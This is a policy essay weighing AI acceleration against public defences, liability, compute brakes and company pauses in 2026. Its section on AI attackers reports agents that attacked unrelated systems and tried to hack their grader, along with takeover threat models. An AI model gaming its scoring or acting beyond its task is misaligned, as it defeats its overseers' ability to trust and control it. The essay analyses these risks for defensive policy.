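Delay would also reduce the economic benefits people get from AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, or about $500 per person. A policy that delayed all of this benefit by a year would deprive them of roughly $172 billion in value.

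These are good arguments against slowing AI down, but most defensive spending doesn't do that. Paying for air filters or DNA screening takes no chips away from anyone training a medical model. Andreessen's moral principle also supports defence, because if a government is to blame for deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, it is also to blame for deaths it could have prevented by blocking an AI-assisted attack.

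It is also unclear how much patients would benefit from faster AI progress in general. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 10% of them work, so patients get ten new treatments. An AI model that doubles the number of candidate drugs without raising the success rate leaves the total at ten, because hospitals can still test only 100. A model that raises the success rate to 15% adds five treatments, and so does a reform that lets hospitals test 150 drugs a year.

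Faster AI can therefore save lives, but so can funding for laboratories and trials. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

### Better general models as defences

General progress may be the best way to build defences. Within about a year of DARPA's contest, general coding agents were repairing more software flaws than the specialised systems that had won it, so a government that had waited could have bought better tools from an AI company.

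This is a good reason not to fund specialised AI systems that the next general model will probably beat, but a weaker reason to leave defence to the market, because attackers can use the same models once they are widely available. Defenders also depend on people and equipment that don't improve when the models do. Open-source maintainers already couldn't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic's models found, and a model that found twice as many would have left them further behind.

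Better models therefore make it more valuable to fund what models can't supply, such as reviewers' time or vaccine factories. If future models can reliably check and install their own repairs, part of this bottleneck will disappear, and the case for waiting for them will be stronger.

### Competition with rivals

Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. President Trump goes further in the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Ford (2025) explains in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats the pursuit of dominance as a race with China.

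The argument depends on two assumptions, that better AI gives a country more power and that its rivals will press ahead whatever it does. If both are true, a country that slows down alone gives up an advantage and may not become any safer. But the same assumptions make defence more urgent. A government that expects its rivals to build strong models should also expect them to use those models against its banks and water companies. Being a few months ahead wouldn't stop a foreign hacker from using an older model to break into an unpatched hospital computer.

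The two aims conflict when a defence requires delay. For example, giving defenders early access to a model postpones its general release. The White House reportedly shortened this early-access period because of fears about American leadership in AI.

### Who should choose the projects?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge about what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that prices bring it together. A central planner doesn't have that knowledge, so Andreessen concludes that central planning is bound to fail. Governments have certainly funded some poor projects. But nobody buys and sells protection against a pandemic that hasn't happened, so companies have no price from which to judge how much people would value it.

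Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2% of the value their technologies create. He takes this as proof that most of the benefit of innovation goes to society. It also means that companies will turn down projects that society would want. Suppose a way of detecting engineered viruses would cost £30 million to develop and be worth £1 billion to the public. A company that captured 2% of that value would earn £20 million, £10 million less than the development cost, so it wouldn't start the project. Some companies capture far more than the average, but one that sells early warning of epidemics probably wouldn't.

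Governments can also encourage defence without choosing the projects. Britain's reimbursement rule made payment firms liable for fraud and left them to work out how to prevent it, so the people who knew most about payments made the detailed decisions. Andreessen himself accepts some public spending. He writes that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research and national defence, but doesn't say whether a network of virus sensors would count as either.

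### A strategy with both aims

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies) combines general acceleration with defence. Many of its recommendations would speed up AI in general. Agencies would find and repeal rules that hinder AI, approve data centres faster, and consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to fund AI projects there.

Other recommendations are defensive. The plan calls for a centre where owners of critical infrastructure can share information about AI-related security threats, and for the government to prepare for failures of AI systems. It also recommends that DARPA lead a programme on making models easier to understand and control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The plan justifies these tests partly by predicting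 that foreign adversaries will soon have models that pose the same dangers.

These are recommendations, and the plan provides no money for them, so support for defence depends on later budgets and laws. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to pass the bill and then provide the money.

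The plan also does not settle what should happen when its aims conflict. It encourages open-weight models because start-ups and researchers can adapt them freely, but criminals can adapt them too. An administration can support both acceleration and defence in a written plan, and its priority may become clear only when it has to give up some of one for the other.

### What would the next pound buy?

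People who want to put defence first point out that companies already spend enormous sums on general AI. Five American technology companies expected capital investments of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Public spending on defence against AI-related harms is harder to add up, because governments spread it over many budgets. The table compares the companies' spending with figures from Stanford HAI, the British package and a proposed American budget in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

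| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, 2026 | Up to $828bn | All capital spending, including some unrelated to AI |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9bn | AI for any purpose |
| US government AI contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $20.4bn | AI for any purpose |
| British AI security programmes, autumn 2026 | £479m | Possibly several years of spending |
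| US export control bureau, proposed for fiscal year 2027 | $414.2m | Protecting advanced technologies of all kinds |

At their 2026 rate, the five companies spend as much as the whole British security package in about seven hours.

The table doesn't show that defence as a whole is short of money, because it compares companies that operate worldwide with the programmes of single governments and leaves out what companies spend on protecting themselves. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that organisations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. The comparison is more useful for defences that no company has much reason to buy, such as repairs to free software or monitoring for new viruses.

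For these, the argument rests on diminishing returns. Suppose the world spends £800 billion on general AI (*G*) and £1 billion on neglected defences (*D*), and that each doubling of either sum adds a fixed amount of benefit. The total benefit is then

*a* ln *G* + *b* ln *D*,

where *a* and *b* measure how much people value a doubling of each. The next pound adds *a*/*G* if it goes to general AI and *b*/*D* if it goes to defence. Even if a doubling of general AI is worth 100 times as much, the next pound does eight times as much good in defence, because general AI already has 800 times the money.

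But the same assumptions don't support giving defence most of the budget. The best split is where the next pound does equal good in both places, which happens when *G* is 100 times *D*. Defence should then get about £7.9 billion of the £801 billion, or 1%, which is almost eight times what it gets now.

In reality, returns on defence may fall faster than this. If only a few dozen people can run a metagenomic sequencing programme, doubling its budget may just raise their salaries. A budget may also be small because there are few good projects to fund, so a funder has to check what extra money would buy.

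The companies' spending may not last either. Four of the five invested more in the third quarter of 2026 than they generated in cash, and on 30 October worries about AI spending helped to cut the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index by more than $1 trillion. But even if the five cut their investments by 90%, they would still invest over $80 billion a year.

The argument also has little bearing on policies that cost almost nothing. Approving a data centre sooner doesn't take money away from a virus-monitoring programme. A government could reasonably speed up permits and also spend its next pound on defence, unless the two compete for something else, such as electricity or officials' time.

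### Losses that nobody can reverse

The stronger reason to prioritise defence is that a very large disaster could destroy the hospitals, governments and supply chains that a society needs to recover. Another reason is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall a virus that has spread or medical records that thieves have published, whereas a country that misses a year of AI progress can often catch up. But irreversibility can't settle the matter by itself, because slower progress can also cause permanent losses when patients die waiting for a treatment.

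A government needs some estimate of the likelihood and cost of such a disaster to weigh it against the benefits of faster AI. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

Suppose a defence costs £50 million a year and would reduce the chance of a £200 billion disaster by a tenth. It breaks even if the chance of the disaster is 1 in 400 a year, because

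1/400 × 1/10 × £200 billion = £50 million.

If the chance is only 1 in 2,000, the defence saves £10 million a year on average and doesn't pay for itself. But if it also prevents £40 million of ordinary losses, as an air filter prevents ordinary flu, it breaks even at 1 in 2,000 too. Insurers can't know the true chance of something that has never happened, but they would have to write down their assumptions, which others could then challenge.

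### Does safety speed up adoption?

Defence could also help AI spread, which supporters of general acceleration want. The Action Plan treats slow adoption as a bigger obstacle than a lack of models, and attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust and partly to unclear standards for managing risk.

Doctors have had good reason to be cautious about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the hospital software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Gathering better evidence before the launch might have delayed this product but made hospitals more willing to try the next one.

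Yet weak safeguards don't deter every buyer. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned on 3 December that AI was becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone could guard against the risks. A company under pressure to cut costs may install AI before dealing with the risk of failures.

A serious accident could then reverse the adoption. Andreessen blames excessive precaution for the slow growth of nuclear power, but accidents also played a part. In 2010 Germany decided to keep its reactors running for longer, but after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 it shut eight of them and set dates for closing the rest. If AI followed the same pattern, an accident at one badly protected power company could set back adoption in other industries and countries.

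### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of AI's effects. They consider AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly. They therefore reject an assumption that both sides often share, that the speed of AI development will determine how society changes.

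Kapoor and his colleagues criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They point out that some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. In medicine, for instance, drugs spend years in clinical trials. Kapoor and his colleagues think the next step is to ask how to make testing faster, including what prevents more of it from being done on computers.

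Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on aligned models or on restricting access. They favour a wide range of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

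Kapoor and colleagues made this case while launching STABL, a research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have some interest in calling it neglected. The subject is getting more attention. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and also cites the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment. A tenth of that money would be about four times the British security package. If that much went to resilience, governments would do best to look for the defences that the foundation leaves out.

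Institutions are often slow to adopt AI, which is also a reason to expect harms before benefits. This supports prioritising defence, because making AI available sooner would help thieves immediately, while hospitals would take longer to benefit.

The strongest objection to this position is that AI may automate AI research and improve faster than institutions can respond. Kapoor and colleagues are testing this possibility. Expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' research papers in the first test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with better models. AI has improved much faster at tasks with easily checked answers, so early failures at open-ended research may be a poor guide to how later models will perform.

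### Who gets protected first?

Security spending can favour large institutions over ordinary people. Big banks and software companies have staff who can help design a programme, test its tools and apply for its money. Of the £479 million for security in Britain's autumn package, only £24 million (5%) was specifically for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. The Action Plan acknowledges that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money, but it mainly offers them shared information and guidance, which are little use without staff to act on them.

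Fixing widely used software protects small organisations as well as large ones. But it doesn't help people whose old phones no longer receive updates, or pensioners who are talked into sending money to criminals.

Simply adding up losses can hide this problem. A bank that loses £10 million and 1,000 pensioners who lose £10,000 each have lost the same amount, but the pensioners will probably suffer more. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging public projects, offers a way to account for this. It allows analysts to multiply a person's gain or loss by

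(median income / person's income)^1.3.

For someone on half the median income, the multiplier is about 2.5. Preventing £5 million of fraud against people on that income would therefore count as about £12.5 million, more than saving a bank £10 million if the bank's losses have a multiplier of 1.

Faster AI progress in general has the same problem. Stanford HAI reports that a few countries, companies and deals attract most AI investment, and that the benefits of AI's expansion are also unevenly shared. The objection is therefore a reason to check who gains from any AI policy, and to spend some defence funding on people who can't protect themselves.

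### Facts and values

Evidence could change people's minds about several of these disagreements. The table suggests what to measure.

| Question of fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do models or institutions hold back the benefits of AI? | How long promising AI tools wait for trials, approval and installation |
| Do better general models help defenders more than attackers? | How many AI-found flaws defenders repair before anyone exploits them |
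| Would rivals press ahead whatever one country does? | Whether foreign developers change their plans after a company or country delays a model |
| Would the next pound do more good in defence? | Losses prevented per pound, compared with the gains from extra public money for general AI |
| Does visible safety speed up adoption? | Whether more hospitals buy a tool when they receive independent test results |

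Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Two ministers could agree that a disaster has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year, and one might still want to spend more than the expected loss to avoid it. People also disagree about how much extra weight to give the losses of the poor, and how much power to give the state in return for protection. Andreessen counts statism among his enemies, while others worry more about what criminals or companies will do if the state is weak.

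Evidence can show what each choice costs, even though it can't settle these questions. If a minister funds the £50 million defence when it is expected to save only £10 million a year, the government is paying £40 million a year for extra caution. Voters can then decide whether they want to pay that much.

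## Is building defences enough if dangerous capabilities are not slowed?

A government that puts defence first can still build its defences too late. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay, and he responds to it in his January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc*. If strong AI were fifty years away, there would be time to build all the defences he wanted. But his critics in AI safety expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that on this timeline governments also have to slow the dangerous work, even if that upsets powerful people.

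Suppose a defence would take ten years to build, or six with extra money, and the threat arrives in three. Even with the money, people would be unprotected for three years. Delaying the threat by two years would reduce that to one. But if the defence took only two years to build, it would be ready in time even if the threat were not delayed.

The objection is therefore strongest for slow projects. Generous and colleagues note that work on America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Many civilian defences can be put in place much faster. A school can buy air filters within a year, though replacing the world's old C code will take far longer.

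Nobody knows when the threat will arrive. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A forecast that changes this much so quickly is a poor basis for choosing a deadline, so it makes sense to have a plan in case the threat comes early.

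### When the attacker is an AI system

Most public defences assume a human attacker, but an AI system might act against the people who run it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, and "high" could mean many probabilities.

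A milder form of the problem has already occurred. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic, though Amodei said that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

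Many defences work whether the attacker is a human or an AI. A DNA supplier can turn down an AI agent's order as easily as a terrorist's, and repairing a software flaw keeps out rogue programs as well as thieves. Buterin relies on this when he lists three ways an AI could take over the world and matches each with a defence: cyber defence against hacking computers, biological defence against creating a plague, and information defence against manipulating people.

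The prospect of arrest discourages fraudsters, but Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter. It might also not need to break in, because an AI agent that manages a hospital's network already has the passwords. Even an agent installed to defend the network could go wrong. Generous and colleagues add that a powerful system might use methods nobody has thought of. Public defences could limit the damage from systems like today's, but nobody can test them against a system far more capable than any that exists.

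### Making people pay for the damage

Buterin is wary of rules tied too closely to current technology. A 2024 California bill, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek produced one of the best models for about $6 million. Buterin prefers liability, which lets victims sue for damage whatever technology caused it.

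Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent to plan its routes, and the agent takes over a university's computers and uses them to shut down a port. Buterin discusses four parties who might have to pay.

- The user is the shipping company. Buterin likes this option best, because users decide what an AI does and would prefer tools that keep responding to their instructions over systems that act alone.
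- The deployer is the business that sells access to the agent. It usually has more money than an individual user and can influence how safe the product is.
- The developer trained the model. Developer liability is hard to apply to open models that others have modified, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed.
- The university owns the equipment that the AI took over. Buterin thinks this option deserves more attention, because it would give everyone with a computer or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it.

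Making owners liable would deal with the externality in the earlier example, where a clinic's unrepaired computers let criminals attack somebody else. But it could also bankrupt a clinic over a software flaw it had no way to repair.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because developers can't pay more than they have. Suppose a developer worth £1 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £200 billion of damage. The expected damage is £200 million, but the developer can lose at most £1 billion, so its own expected loss is only £1 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but only up to the amount insurers could pay. Buterin also acknowledges that lawsuits don't reach armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI.

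### An emergency brake on computing power

If Buterin were convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a standing ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for that ratio, although the speed of Covid-19 vaccine development suggests that urgency can help a great deal.

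The brake would be a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would stop unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided signatures every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one company's hardware and leave a competitor's running.

Buterin's design is meant to address military exemptions. Safety laws usually exempt a country's own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. Under this design, the same signature unlocks every machine, so exemptions would be harder to grant once the chips are in place. Inspectors would check random data centres for the chip. However, a powerful country could still order hardware without the chip for its army, or refuse to let inspectors in.

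The all-or-nothing rule would also stop useful work. Hospitals, vaccine designers and teams using AI to repair software would lose most of their computing power along with everyone else. Each of the three bodies would have a veto over much of the world's AI, which is a lot of central power for a programme based on distrust of it. Buterin would still rather limit everyone equally than have one country win the race and impose limits on the rest.

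It would also take years to install the brake. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, nobody retires old hardware, and every new machine has the chip. After *n* years, the share of capacity with the chip is

1 − 1/2^*n*,

or 87.5% after three years and about 94% after four. A 90% cut would therefore be possible only in the fourth year, and a 99% cut in the seventh. If superintelligence could arrive in five years, governments would have to start almost immediately.

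Buterin calls both of his proposals "temporary stopgaps" because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. Cheaper AI would also make the brake less effective while it was on. If the computing needed for a given task fell 13-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found costs falling, a task that once needed all the world's computing capacity would need only a tenth of it after eleven months. The decline would probably be slower, though, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

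### How much did companies slow down in 2026?

No government has such a brake, but two leading companies slowed some of their own work in 2026. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no specific incident prompted it. Amodei may extend it if safety work goes too slowly, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

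*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both claims can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of its lead while its own research and its competitors' training continue.

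OpenAI stopped more of its work, but for less time. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes help OpenAI contain its own models, but they do not protect a hospital from an attack by somebody else's model.

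#### Agreed limits

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

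The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

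The score is easy to calculate but may not closely reflect how dangerous a model is. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity would also leave out the gains that Goemans and colleagues describe from tools and extra computing time, because these don't change how well the model itself predicts text.

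Constantin also points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal doesn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities until someone settles those questions.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei, however, proposes binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions, because the science of risk assessment is weak, but prefers giving the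 government this power to letting companies judge themselves.

### What could defenders do with the time?

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company would be barred from using a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day period. Lifland estimates how long each period would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The table compares these estimates and some longer delays with defensive tasks.

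| Slowdown | Time gained | Defensive task for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days | Open-source maintainers repair up to ten flaws that Claude found |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work | Companies take a median of 43 days to install a critical patch |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | A maintainer takes the usual 90 days to repair a flaw, and a company takes 43 more to install the repair |
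| Buterin's computing cut | 1–2 years, if it works | Moderna took eleven months from designing its Covid-19 vaccine to authorisation |
| Delay of superintelligence to 2040 | More than a decade, if it would otherwise arrive soon | The first Columbia-class submarine takes about eleven years to build |

The estimates for waiting periods are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on companies following the rule even while progress is rapid. For the longer waiting period, the forecasters also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

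On these figures, company delays of a few weeks give public defences almost no extra time, but they may be more useful inside the company. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects. Even if they moved for only six weeks, they would do more than eleven person-years of work. That work could also help with the danger that public defences handle worst, a model that acts against its operators.

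Amodei thinks slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now that models can act as agents, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Others think much longer delays are necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. The group proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious. If China still raced ahead, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a full pause as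 infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### If the capability spreads anyway

Slowing the leading companies achieves less if others can soon offer the same abilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Users who retrain it can weaken its safeguards, even by accident. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta prohibited military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them. One company can also release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

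Open models were also only four to five months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to British government testers. Goemans and colleagues also cite an open DeepSeek model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

In some cases, a delay by one company could leave defenders less time to prepare. Suppose a company would have built a model with a new hacking ability in January, and an open model will match it in June. If the company starts six weeks late and the open model's developer doesn't, defenders with early access get about three and a half months to prepare instead of five. Delaying the open release by six weeks instead would give them six and a half months. A government that wants to protect hospitals should therefore care more about when an ability becomes widely available than about when it first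 appears. These figures would change if the open developer learned from the leading company's models, because the company's delay might then hold back the open model as well.

These are strong reasons to build resilience, since some dangerous abilities will probably spread whatever the leading companies do, but they are weaker reasons to give up on limits. Developers of the strongest open models also need large data centres, so an international agreement could cover them. Özcan and colleagues recommend that developers open each model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows, and that governments also invest in preparedness. The spread of older abilities also does not settle what to do about a new system that might escape from the company that trains it, because the danger could come before anyone else had a comparable model.

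### When the two policies help or hinder each other

A delay protects people permanently only if someone uses the time to prepare. If nobody repairs software or builds vaccine factories during an extra year, the same threat arrives a year later and the same weaknesses remain. Slowing down is therefore most valuable for defences that are already under way and will soon be ready, and for alignment research, which has to come before the model it is meant to make safe.

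Building defences and slowing capabilities can compete for people and budgets. Limits on AI require experts who can test models and inspect data centres, some of whom could otherwise be securing hospitals. At Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, a larger testing team could mean fewer resilience grants. Pausing AI could also delay defensive work. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools against careless or malicious uses of AI, and the pause Buterin describes would switch most of them off.

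Building defences and slowing capabilities may compete more for political support than for money. Buterin's 2023 essay appealed both to Andreessen and to people who feared that AI would kill everyone, probably in part because it didn't propose specific ways to slow anyone down. A defence bill that also limited computing power could lose supporters like Andreessen. But a bill without any limits could let ministers claim that they had dealt with the danger. Generous and colleagues describe a long-standing reluctance to spend on protection against threats that might never appear, and a well-publicised pause could make that spending seem even less urgent.

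Some measures both slow dangerous capabilities and strengthen defences. Liability discourages careless releases and gives companies a reason to secure their computers. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to slow AI research by stopping a company from using a new model to build a stronger one, but defenders could use the new model from the first day. The rule would also speed up defence if governments gave vetted security teams access during that period and paid maintainers to review the repairs.
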